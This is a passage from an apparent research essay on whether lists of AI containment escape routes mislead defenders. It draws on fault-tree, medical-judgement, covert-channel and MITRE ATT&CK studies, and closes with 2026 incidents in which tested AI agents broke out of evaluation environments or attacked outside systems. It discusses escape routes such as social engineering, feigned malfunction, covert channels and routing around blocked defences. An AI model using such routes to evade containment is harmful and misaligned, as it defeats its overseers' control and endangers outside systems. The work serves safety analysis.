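*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to models adapted to a particular field. The researchers asked each model whether each STRIDE category applied to a given threat, and scored the answers by hand. They separately counted unusable answers, such as those that were empty, invented a category, or gave an explanation that contradicted the label.

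Accuracy alone would be a poor measure for this task. If each threat belonged to just one of the six categories, a model that always answered "does not apply" would get five of six labels right, an accuracy of 83 per cent, without identifying a single threat correctly. The researchers therefore also calculated precision and recall.

Both studies start with threats already described, and a model that sorts these perfectly may still be unable to find a new one. Neither study measures whether people find more threats with a model's help. A useful experiment would give one group of analysts a catalogue and another group the same catalogue and a model, then check both groups' results against a set of threats that neither had seen.

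### How far the results apply to AI containment

All these studies concern ordinary software, and the threats in them come mostly from human attackers. The catalogues they used also draw on long experience of real attacks, which the containment lists lack. A laboratory that relies on those lists may therefore not benefit as the air traffic experts did.

The containment lists are much shorter than the German catalogue, so their readers are less likely to get lost, but they are also very general. Under the guidelines in the air traffic experiment, an analyst who wrote only "social engineering" would have scored poorly. To turn that entry into a useful threat, somebody has to work out which employees the AI can reach, what it could offer them, and what they can connect or switch off. This takes knowledge of the laboratory, which a general catalogue cannot supply.

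The tendency to overlook listed threats is more likely to carry over to AI containment, because it depends on how people use a catalogue, not on who the attacker is. Giving everyone on a containment team a copy does not ensure that the team considers every entry. The team can ask for a written answer to each entry, including a reason for any it decides does not apply.

A direct test on containment would be feasible. Researchers could build a test environment with known weaknesses and ask several teams to find them, some with a published list of escape channels and some without. Both groups would need experts and novices, so that the experiment measures how much the list helps each kind of participant. The researchers would also have to include and count weaknesses that are not on the list, because otherwise the list would already describe every weakness the teams were asked to find.

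## Does a catalogue hide what it leaves out?

The students who used STRIDE overlooked many threats that the catalogue listed. A threat missing from the catalogue is harder to find, because readers have no prompt to think of it. Whether catalogues mislead people depends partly on how much readers allow for unlisted threats. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people allow for unlisted possibilities, but in studies about broken-down cars and hospital patients rather than contained AI.

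### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from something going wrong and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) calls such diagrams essential for evaluating how complex systems fail. Analysts need them most when a technology is too new to have a long record of accidents, as nuclear power was in the 1970s. The containment researchers listed AI escape channels for much the same reason.

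The three psychologists tested whether people notice when a tree lacks large branches. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many delays came from each cause on the tree. One group saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". The other two groups saw pruned trees, with only three of the six causes and the same final branch. The average answers, shown here in per cent, are from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*.

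| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Share that "other" should have received | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

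Leaving ignition failures off a diagram doesn't make them less common. Students with the first pruned tree should therefore have moved the shares of the three missing causes to "all other problems", raising it to 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8 per cent. They gave it 14.0 per cent. They assigned most of the missing share to the causes they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent. Students with the second pruned tree gave "all other problems" 22.7 per cent, when it should have received 61.1 per cent.

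Slovic and colleagues also found that removing large sections of the tree had little influence on how complete people judged it to be. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. A short list can therefore make the whole risk look smaller, as well as distort how people divide it among its causes.

The figures for what "other" should have received come from the students who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other, but not which was closer to the truth. The full tree may have led its readers to overestimate rare causes. In either case, people's judgements depended heavily on which causes the tree showed.

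Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did the same task. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0 per cent. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5 per cent, when it should have had 44.1. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", against 16 per cent for students with the same tree. With so few mechanics the difference may not be reliable, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found, in its first experiment, that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned list, though they still did not adjust fully.

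### Why "other" gets too little

There are several possible reasons, and not all of them mean that the list has hidden something. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the tree's cover story was, and separately observed people generating causes of the fault, so they could isolate the effect of availability.

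Availability means how easily something comes to mind. If this is the reason, a student who sees no ignition branch doesn't think of the ignition, and the omission has done real harm. Ambiguity would be less harmful. The student may remember the ignition but count it as a kind of battery trouble, in which case the estimate still includes the risk. The same could easily happen with the containment lists, because their classes overlap a good deal. Somebody whose list has no entry for a feigned malfunction may still think of one and put it under social engineering.

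A reader may also find the tree credible, assuming that whoever drew it knew about cars and would have included the main causes. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is less reasonable for containment lists, because the people who wrote them had almost no escapes to study.

Two medical experiments suggest that none of the three reasons is enough by itself. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had a list with five named diagnoses and "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 per cent. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, three of which were now named, a total of 69 per cent. Gastroenteritis,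 which was on both lists, was given 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

Here the doctors may have forgotten an illness until the list reminded them of it. Forgetting is a poor explanation of the second experiment, in which 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University considered a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: death in hospital, later death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164. The physicians did not need reminding that a patient may live for five years, and the four periods were unambiguous. They also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take their own question as a hint. Apparently, naming an outcome was enough to make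 it seem more likely relative to the outcomes left unnamed.

Some of the rise in "other" may come from pruned trees having fewer categories, not from anyone noticing a gap. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's estimates lean towards an equal share for each category they are given. An equal share was about 14 per cent in the full car tree, which had seven categories, and 25 per cent in a pruned tree, which had four. But this leaning cannot explain the whole shortfall. It would pull a correct answer of 46.8 per cent down no further than 25, and the students gave 14.0. The answers for the other pruned tree and from the mechanics were also below 25 per cent.

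### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a single account of such findings. It attaches probabilities to descriptions of events, whereas ordinary probability theory attaches them to the events themselves. A person can therefore assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

Each description A has a support value s(A), the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the person's judged probability of A is

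P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The second part of the theory concerns what happens when a broad description is split, or "unpacked". Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the rule. If H is a broad description and H₁ and H₂ divide it between them, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

A vague description never gets more support than a list of its parts, and usually gets less.

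Suppose an analyst thinks about how a contained AI is most likely to get out. The list names social engineering and software flaws, and has an entry for "some other way". She gives each of the two named routes a support of 3. If she considered the other ways separately, she would give 2 to release by an insider, 1 to tampering with the tests and 1 to messages to people outside the team, which makes 4. But they are packed together, and she gives the package only half of that, 2. Her judged probability of "some other way" is then

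2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 per cent

A colleague now replaces the entry with its three parts. If she gives each its full support, their total is

4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40 per cent

She has learned nothing new about the AI or the box. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two named routes keep their full support throughout.)

Koehler and colleagues use a weight, w, for the fraction of support that a residual category keeps from its parts. It was 0.5 in the example. At 1 nothing would be lost, and at 0 people would ignore the category. The published averages allow a rough estimate of w in the experiments on cars and diagnoses. With the first pruned tree, for instance, the students' odds of "other" against the named causes were 14.0 to 85.7, or 0.163. With the full tree, the odds of the causes that "other" had covered were 46.8 to 53.3, or 0.878. Dividing 0.163 by 0.878 gives a w of about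 0.19.

| Who judged | Share given to "other" | Share when more of its contents had names | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 14.0% | 46.8% | 0.19 |
| Students, second pruned tree | 22.7% | 61.1% | 0.19 |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 21.5% | 44.1% | 0.35 |
| Hospital doctors, short list of diagnoses | 50% | 69% | 0.45 |

This treats a group's average as if it were one person's judgement, so the second decimal place means little. Still, the two groups of students look very different in the raw figures and come out the same here, as we would expect if the theory is roughly right. In both groups, "other" got about a fifth of the support that the possibilities it covers got when they were listed. The professionals also discounted "other", but by less.

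Koehler and colleagues also propose that the discount grows with the evidence for whatever a person is looking at:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

where A is the possibility under consideration and b is a positive constant. They asked 115 people at Stanford to judge a student's main subject from one course the student had taken, given that it was economics, political science, psychology or sociology. People judged each subject separately, and for all but seven of them the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The excess was larger after a course that suited all four subjects, such as statistics, than after one that suited none of them well, such as modern physics. Their explanation is that a person with a strong candidate spends less effort on the alternatives.

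If this carries over to containment, the most vivid entry on a list could distract readers the most from the other entries. Yudkowsky's AI-box games are a good story and make persuasion easy to imagine. A reader convinced that an AI could talk its way out may give less thought to escape through the graphics drivers.

### A list with "other" and a list without

Of the four containment lists that describe attacks, only Barrett and Baum's has an entry for escape methods that the designers did not anticipate. The experiments suggest that users of their model will give this entry too little weight.

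Suppose unanticipated methods would deserve 50 per cent of the probability of escape if somebody could list them all. With the students' weight of 0.19, a user would give the residual entry about 16 per cent. The figure would be 26 per cent with the mechanics' weight and 31 per cent with the doctors'. Nobody knows the right weight for people who study AI containment, but an estimate for a residual entry probably needs raising more often than lowering.

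An entry for unnamed routes is still better than none, even if people underrate it. If a team divides all of the probability of escape among the named routes, every other route gets zero, whatever its members believe.

All the students in the fault-tree study saw a tree of some kind, so the results compare longer lists with shorter ones and do not show that a list is worse than no list. Support theory predicts that a catalogue will make people more worried at first. Someone with no list has to judge "the AI gets out" as one vague possibility. Naming fifteen ways out unpacks that possibility and should make escape seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues mention a case of this kind, in which leading researchers on recombinant DNA drew public attention to the remote risk of contamination by new organisms and soon regretted it as speculation about hypothetical dangers spread.

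False confidence becomes a danger later, when the team has defended against everything on the list and has to judge how likely the AI is to escape by a route that isn't on it. What remains is a single vague possibility, of the kind people discount. Staff who read a long catalogue could therefore be frightened into building good defences and later trust them too much.

Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees give people a false sense of security and so encourage building on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before the dams. A laboratory that trusts its container might similarly give a more dangerous system more freedom inside it. The comparison is imperfect because people on a flood plain are reacting to a dam, not to a list of ways dams fail.

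### Does a warning help?

One reply is that containment papers warn their readers about omissions. Armstrong and Babcock and colleagues all expect to have missed some routes, so anyone who reads their papers closely should know that the lists are probably incomplete.

But the students were also warned, in their instructions, that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that this was why the tree had a branch for all other problems. They read this immediately before making their estimates, yet on the first pruned tree they still gave "other" less than a third of what it should have had. A sentence of caution several pages away from a list is unlikely to do more. It may also go missing when somebody else copies the list, much as one of Yampolskiy's classes did in the later survey.

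Redelmeier and colleagues found that leaving possibilities off a list can affect decisions as well as estimates, even when people are told that other possibilities exist. They described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students at the University of Toronto and asked whether they would order a brain scan. All the students were told that many diagnoses were possible. One version of the case named only sinusitis, which does not normally call for a scan, and the other also named four more serious conditions. Of the students given the shorter list, 20 per cent would have ordered the scan, compared with 32 per cent of those given the longer one. If engineers behave like these students, the length of a list could affect which tests they run.

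A tidy list may reassure containment researchers less easily than it did the students, because most of these researchers already think confinement will fail against a very capable system. The engineers who later use the list to set up a test environment may not share that pessimism.

### Remedies

General training in judgement helps only a little. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 per cent of the time but were right only 73 per cent. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to match confidence to accuracy. This group did somewhat better, but its answers at odds of 50 to 1 or more, which should have been right at least 98 per cent of the time, were right only 83 per cent.

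Unpacking works better, at least in that it changes the answers. Redelmeier and colleagues say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect, but they advise doctors to split broad categories and compare equally specific possibilities. A doctor who suspects gastroenteritis should weigh it against appendicitis and other particular illnesses rather than against "something else".

A containment team can do this with any route that somebody has thought of, but not with the unknown routes that the residual category is supposed to cover. Researchers already knew about the pruned branches in the car experiment and the extra diagnoses. The nearest substitute is to split "other" by where the gap might be, such as hardware that nobody has examined, staff who have had no training, or a permission that someone granted for another purpose. These descriptions are still vague, but each gives the team somewhere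 to look.

Unpacking can also make an estimate too high, because it raises the total whether or not the total was too low. In the heart attack experiment, all four groups of physicians gave their outcome a higher probability than the medical literature supports. A team that splits "other" into twenty frightening parts will probably get a larger number, but the increase would not be a discovery about the AI. Unpacking is safer for prompting a search than for measuring risk.

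### An experiment on containment lists

No one seems to have published a measurement of how complete readers think a containment paper's list is. The case that these lists mislead people therefore rests on an analogy with studies of car faults and medical diagnoses. The analogy is fairly good, because the effect appears in students, mechanics and doctors and across different subjects. But those studies had people estimate percentages on a questionnaire, which is different from spending a week trying to break out of a sandbox. Separate research on how examples narrow the new ideas people produce is more directly relevant to the search for escape routes.

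An experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would build a test environment with, say, 20 known escape routes and recruit engineers who do this kind of work. One group would get no list, a second would get a list of ten of the routes, a third would get the same list with an entry for "other", and a fourth would get the same list with "other" split into kinds. Half of each group with a list would also get a written warning that the list was incomplete. After a fixed time, everyone would report the routes they had found and estimate what share of the total they had found.

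The key measure is the gap between the share of routes engineers believe they have found and the share they have actually found. Suppose engineers without a list find 8 of the 20 routes, or 40 per cent, and believe they have found half. Engineers with the list find 12, or 60 per cent, and believe they have found 90 per cent. The list would then have helped them find more routes, but they would overestimate their success by 30 percentage points instead of 10. If the gap were no larger with the list than without it, the claim that the list creates false confidence would be wrong, at least for lists and engineers like these. The researchers should also record how long engineers keep looking after they reach the last entry, because an engineer might say that the list is incomplete and stop anyway.

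People may give a modest estimate because it sounds prudent, so the researchers should ask them to bet money on it. Slovic and colleagues describe such a bet, offered to participants who had given odds of 50 to 1 or more on some of their answers. For each of those answers, participants would pay a dollar if it was wrong, and the experimenters would pay them a dollar if a chip drawn from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones was red. The bet favoured anyone whose confidence was justified. Most participants were eager to play, and they lost so much that the experimenters gave them their money back afterwards.

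## How much does a catalogue miss, and can that be estimated?

People tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out, so a containment team should not rely on its own impression of what is missing. Nobody can count the missing entries directly, but later discoveries have exposed gaps in some older security catalogues, and statisticians have a method for estimating how often something new will turn up.

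### Eleven patterns for 109 covert channels

Wendzel, Zander and colleagues (2014), in *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques*, examined 109 ways of hiding messages in the traffic between computers, which researchers had developed between 1987 and 2013. They sorted the techniques by what the sender does. For example, the sender may put data in a part of the message header that nobody uses, or vary the time between one message and the next. (The header carries the address and other delivery instructions.) Eleven patterns were enough for all 109 techniques, and four patterns accounted for 76 of them, or 69.7 per cent:

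- unused parts of a header (24 techniques)
- extra space that the sender adds to a message (21)
- a choice among the values that a field may hold (21)
- fields that should contain a random number (10)

Many techniques were therefore variations on older ones, so a countermeasure against a whole pattern may also stop unpublished techniques.

Wendzel and colleagues expected the list to grow. They planned a public wiki where researchers could propose new patterns, which moderators would check against the existing ones before accepting them. The current version of the list, the Information Hiding Patterns Project's *Network Covert Channel Taxonomy*, has 20 main patterns.

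| Origin of the pattern | Number |
|---|---|
| On the original list, sometimes under another name | 10 |
| Split from the eleventh original pattern | 2 |
| Added when the list began to cover message content | 4 |
| Other additions | 4 |

The four patterns for message content are weak evidence of what the first survey overlooked, because Wendzel and colleagues had said that hiding data in content, such as a picture or recorded speech, was outside their scope. Three of the four are also versions of older patterns.

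Of the remaining four, message timing looks like a reclassification. An earlier survey that the researchers used already had a category for it, and they had filed one channel, which delays acknowledgements, under the time between messages. In the more distinctive temperature pattern, the sender keeps a third computer busy so that its processor warms up, which slightly changes the speed of its clock, and the receiver reads the clock. The last two patterns date from 2021. In one, the sender disconnects other devices from a central computer, and the receiver watches which reconnect. The other uses resets instead, and the project's blog post *Steganography Hiding Patterns Taxonomy* (2021) describes it as a special form of the first.

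The original patterns held up well for the network traffic they came from. Perhaps two clearly new ideas, temperature and reconnections, appeared in about eight years. *Pattern Collection*, a version of the list from March 2022, already has the same 20 main patterns as the current one. But nobody seems to have counted how many later techniques fitted the old patterns, and what counts as new depends partly on who keeps the list. *A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2021) points out that a sender who causes a reconnection may only be choosing a value, which is an old pattern, while what the receiver sees needed a new pattern.

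The patterns did much worse outside network traffic. In the 2021 revision, researchers tried to extend them to messages hidden in images, text, file systems and industrial machinery, and found that the existing categories made this difficult. A network engineer treats a picture as mere content, but someone who hides messages in pictures is mainly interested in the picture itself. The researchers therefore abandoned the division between content and everything else. They also replaced a distinction between sender-side and receiver-side patterns that *Towards deriving insights into data hiding methods using pattern-based approach* had introduced three years earlier.

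Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods*, report that the 2021 revision still had inconsistencies and lacked patterns for several fields. They designed their new taxonomy to fit "all known domains" of the subject, including AI, though no one could promise that a taxonomy will fit domains not yet known.

The containment lists may age more like the second case than the first, because most of the people who wrote them had an oracle or an imagined superintelligence in mind, while laboratories now test agents that write code and use tools.

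### A covered entry is not a detected attack

Even a listed route may stay open after someone has marked it as covered. The best evidence comes from MITRE ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. It groups the techniques by the attacker's goal, such as gaining entry or stealing data. Companies use it to judge security products, and at least 19 vendors have cited it in their advertising.

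Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether coverage of the ATT&CK catalogue is a good measure of security. They examined the detection rules of three commercial products from October 2022. Each rule describes computer activity that should raise an alarm, and the vendor labels it with one or more techniques from the catalogue. A product covers a technique if at least one of its rules has that label. They also examined Sigma, a free collection of rules that anyone can contribute to.

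| Rules | Labelled rules | Techniques covered, out of 191 | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | – |

The last column uses the vendors' own risk scores. Analysts who have more alarms than they can review usually start with the high-risk ones. For the two products with such scores, about half of the coverage came from lower-risk rules whose alarms an analyst might never review.

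The three products together left 53 of the techniques, or 27.7 per cent, uncovered. Three researchers read the catalogue's descriptions of these techniques to find out why, and sometimes found more than one reason. No effective way existed to detect 21 of them, often because a rule would set off too many false alarms. Thirteen targeted equipment other than the computers the products monitor, and 8 took place on other organisations' systems, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor who insisted on 100 per cent coverage could therefore make a product worse, because useful alarms would be harder to find among the false ones.

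One of the 53 was phishing for information, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing it. Rules about computer activity are poorly suited to detecting that. Social engineering, the only class on all four containment lists, may be just as hard to cover with software.

A covered technique may go undetected mainly because it can be carried out in many ways, and a rule usually detects only one of them. Between 10 and 13 per cent of techniques had just one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, yet each of these techniques counts as one covered entry. If attackers know 20 ways to carry out a technique and a product detects one of them, the technique counts as fully covered even though the product detects only 5 per cent of the ways.

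The vendors also disagreed about which entries their rules covered. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malicious software or a criminal group, that at least two of the products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared a label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a criminal group does many things. But Elastic and Splunk also gave different labels to nearly identical rules for suspicious use of one network tool. Elastic labelled the behaviour as an attempt to control the computer, and Splunk labelled it as data theft. The two products would therefore get credit for covering different entries even though they would raise an alarm at much the same events.

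MITRE's catalogue includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, so it may miss new attacks. MITRE warns users not to treat it as a checklist, and its staff told the researchers that the most common misconception is that the catalogue is complete. A company that assesses cyber risks reported that its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean they were 90 per cent secure.

Virkud and colleagues compared rules and labels but didn't attack the products, so they cannot say how many attacks get through. A general rule might stop a threat that its description doesn't mention. Their results do show that the coverage figure is a poor guide.

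The share of escapes that a containment team's defences stop is the product of three quantities: the share of escapes that use a listed class, the share of those for which the team has a defence, and the share of those that the defence stops. In an invented example where these are 85, 90 and 60 per cent, the defences stop about 46 per cent of escapes (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60). A team can measure the third quantity by attacking its own container. The first is harder to measure because it depends on escapes by routes nobody has listed.

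### Estimating the chance of something new

I. J. Good published a way to estimate such a quantity in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate applies to any collection of cases that people have sorted into classes:

chance that the next case belongs to an unseen class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

In a hypothetical catalogue, laboratories have recorded 40 escapes and sorted them into 12 classes. Two classes account for 26 of the escapes, four classes have two each, and six have one each. The estimate is the number of classes with one escape divided by the total number of escapes, which is 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent.

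This works because the 41st escape should be about as likely to be of a new class as the 40th was. Six of the 40 escapes are the only ones in their class, so if the escapes had happened in random order, there would have been a 6 in 40 chance that the last one was of a new class.

The method estimates how often new classes will turn up, not how many exist, so it doesn't require a full list of escape channels. The 15 per cent could come from one fairly common class that happened not to appear, or from a hundred rare ones.

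Forty cases also leave a wide margin of error. If f₁ is the number of classes seen once, f₂ the number seen twice and n the number of cases, an approximate standard error is

√(f₁ − f₁² ÷ n + 2f₂) ÷ n

With f₁ = 6, f₂ = 4 and n = 40, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent range, about two standard errors either way, runs from zero to about a third.

The estimate also depends on how broadly people define the classes. If the laboratories merged the six single escapes into one class called "other technical faults", no class would have exactly one case and the estimate would fall to zero. If they put every escape in its own class, the estimate would rise to 100 per cent. A sensible rule is to put two escapes in the same class only if one defence would have stopped both.

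The covert-channel survey provides a small test. Each of the eleven original patterns has at least two published examples, so the estimate for a new main pattern is zero. If the sub-patterns are counted separately, one has only a single published example, which gives 1 ÷ 109, or about 0.9 per cent. Both figures fit the slow growth of the network list. But the estimate applies only to the kind of case that people collected, and the survey excluded messages hidden in pictures, so anyone who had applied it to those would have been badly misled.

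### Why an adversary breaks the estimate

The method assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones and that the cases are independent. This is reasonable for butterflies, because a butterfly's species does not depend on which species have already been catalogued. The assumptions may not hold for a contained AI, which could choose its escape route based on what its operators have blocked.

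Suppose the 40 escapes involved systems that paid no attention to the defences, and a laboratory now blocks all 12 known classes perfectly. A similar system would make about 15 per cent of its attempts through classes not yet seen, and the other 85 per cent would fail. But a system that avoids the blocked routes might make every attempt by a route that isn't on the list. The 40 cases don't show how many such routes it could find or how often it would succeed.

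The records may be unrepresentative even without this kind of avoidance, because they leave out covert channels that work well enough to go unnoticed. Repeated cases can also distort the estimate. If one system repeats the same trick 30 more times and the laboratory records each as a separate case, the estimate falls from 15 per cent (6 ÷ 40) to about 9 per cent (6 ÷ 70), although the laboratory has learned almost nothing about other routes.

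The estimate is more useful for accidents and for systems that exploit whatever they come across without trying to avoid the defences. For a system that avoids known defences, the estimate is at best a rough minimum for how often the system will try something new. The estimate could also help a team decide when to stop testing. If independent testers who have not seen the catalogue keep finding routes that no other tester found, the team should keep looking.

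### The floor set by unlisted routes

Teams often respond to uncertainty about one barrier by adding others. Turchin, who listed more than fifty defences, calculates what this could achieve. He counts about 30 measures that a laboratory could use simultaneously and independently, and assumes that each fails nine times out of ten. The chance that all of them fail is then

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

On these assumptions, thirty poor defences would together hold about 96 per cent of the time. The nine-in-ten figure is illustrative, not measured, but the method seems to imply that a laboratory could reach almost any level of safety by adding enough barriers.

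The promise fails if the AI can find a route that bypasses all of them. Let u be the chance that it finds and uses such a route. If it doesn't, it has to get through n independent barriers, each of which fails with probability q. The chance of escape is

u + (1 − u) × qⁿ

Adding barriers reduces the second term but not u, so the chance of escape cannot fall below u. The table uses Turchin's failure rate of nine in ten.

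| Number of barriers | Chance of escape if u = 0 | Chance of escape if u = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 5.0% |

With 30 barriers, a 5 per cent chance of bypassing them all more than doubles the risk. Adding 70 more barriers reduces the risk by only 4 percentage points.

A barrier may stop an attack that its designers never imagined, as Luuk's physical keys might. The floor is therefore lower than the chance that the AI uses an unlisted route. A laboratory can lower it further by adding a barrier of a different kind, but not by adding another with the same blind spot.

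### Are Turchin's measures independent?

Turchin's result also depends heavily on the barriers failing independently, and his own account gives reason to doubt that they would. Several of his measures require people to read the AI's thoughts, for example to catch the moment when it turns against its keepers or to notice if it realises that it is in a simulation. These measures would fail together if the keepers could not read its thoughts, and Turchin acknowledges that the internal workings of most current neural networks are opaque.

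Even more of the measures depend on how capable the AI is. Turchin calls preventing unlimited self-improvement the main instrument of boxing, because he thinks an AI that cannot improve itself cannot break the other defences and one that improves without limit is almost impossible to stop. If he is right, the other measures are much more likely to fail once this one does.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine two equally likely cases. In one the AI is weak and each barrier fails 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In the other it is strong and every barrier fails. Averaged over the two cases, each barrier fails 90 per cent of the time, exactly as Turchin assumes. But the chance that all 30 fail is now

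0.5 × 0.8³⁰ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.501

That is about twelve times his figure, with no unlisted route and the same average failure rate for each barrier. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the difference. The laboratory would have to test whether a system that gets through one barrier is then more likely to get through the next.

These objections apply less to Turchin's advice to limit the number of uses, because it doesn't depend on knowing the escape route. His example is a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error at each use. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, and for 10,000 uses it falls to about 37 per cent. The laboratory would still have to justify the figure of 1 in 10,000, which has to include the routes nobody has listed.

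### How nuclear analysts declare their gaps

Turchin borrowed his levels of defence from nuclear power, where engineers have long known that a single event can disable several safeguards. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the plant's emergency diesel generators. Nuclear engineers also have an established way of handling events missing from their lists.

A probabilistic risk assessment sets out the sequences of events that could damage a reactor and estimates how likely each one is. In its guidance NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in these assessments. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how the plant behaves, such as whether a seal would survive the loss of cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the assessment leaves out. The Commission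 expects plant owners to address all three when they rely on an assessment, for example to justify a change to the plant.

The guidance further divides completeness uncertainty into omissions the analysts know about and those they don't. An assessment may knowingly leave out earthquakes, or the periods when the reactor is shut down. Analysts may have no accepted method for assessing some influences, such as how well the organisation runs.

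The Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 lets owners deal with a known omission by extending the analysis, accepting a stricter limit on the risk they have calculated, or arguing that the omission does not matter for the decision at hand. Nobody can make that argument about an unknown omission, so the Commission relies on measures that do not depend on a complete list: several layers of defence, generous safety margins, and monitoring after a change to check that the plant behaves as expected.

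A containment catalogue could declare its gaps in the same way. The entries below are examples of what a laboratory might write.

| Gap | Why the catalogue does not cover it | What the laboratory does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics drivers | Too much code for the team to review | Assumes that the AI can break through them and puts another barrier outside |
| Staff outside the containment team | Nobody has checked what they can connect or switch off | Keeps the AI's output from them until somebody has checked |
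| Timing channels | The team's method finds only storage channels | Allows no outside program to run on the same machine |
| Undiscovered physics | No method exists | States the gap and accepts it |
| Routes that nobody has thought of | Unknown | Limits the number of uses and guards critical systems separately |

The first three rows are probably the most valuable because somebody can act on them. They also describe the kind of gap that mattered most in the covert-channel catalogue, whose greatest difficulties came from areas its compilers had openly excluded. Readers who took those exclusions seriously would have known where not to rely on the list.

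The nuclear model has limits because reactor analysts have decades of operating experience, which the containment researchers lacked, and because a reactor doesn't search for the sequences of events its analysts missed, as an AI might. A table of gaps also may not make readers more careful, since they tend to give omissions too little weight even after a warning. A laboratory can rely less on readers' caution by attaching a rule to each gap, such as one that no system above a stated level of ability may run on a machine until somebody has examined the machine's drivers.

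## Did the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 use catalogued routes?

Containment researchers published their lists of escape routes between 2012 and 2021, when they had almost no escapes to study. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real computer systems. These accounts allow a rough check of the lists.

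All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Evaluators typically told a model to break into a computer on a simulated network, and often switched off some of the model's safeguards to measure what it could do.

- According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on its models got out through software flaws in July and broke into Hugging Face.
- Three Claude models reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed and entered the systems of three organisations, the first of them in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
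- The UK's AI Security Institute describes in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) how agents with permitted internet access tried in late July to trick outsiders into accepting malicious code.
- OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website during a test with the evaluation company Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).
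- Meta said that one of its models exploited a flaw in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access, as Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's three cases also happened at Irregular. The Hugging Face incident was the only one in which agents broke through a barrier meant to keep them in. AISI writes that none of its agents escaped the sandbox, and Irregular says the same of its own cases, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But nobody had permitted these attacks on outside systems, so all five incidents belong in the comparison.

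### Matching the routes to the lists

One incident can involve several routes, so the table gives each route its own row. The comparison includes Lampson's list.

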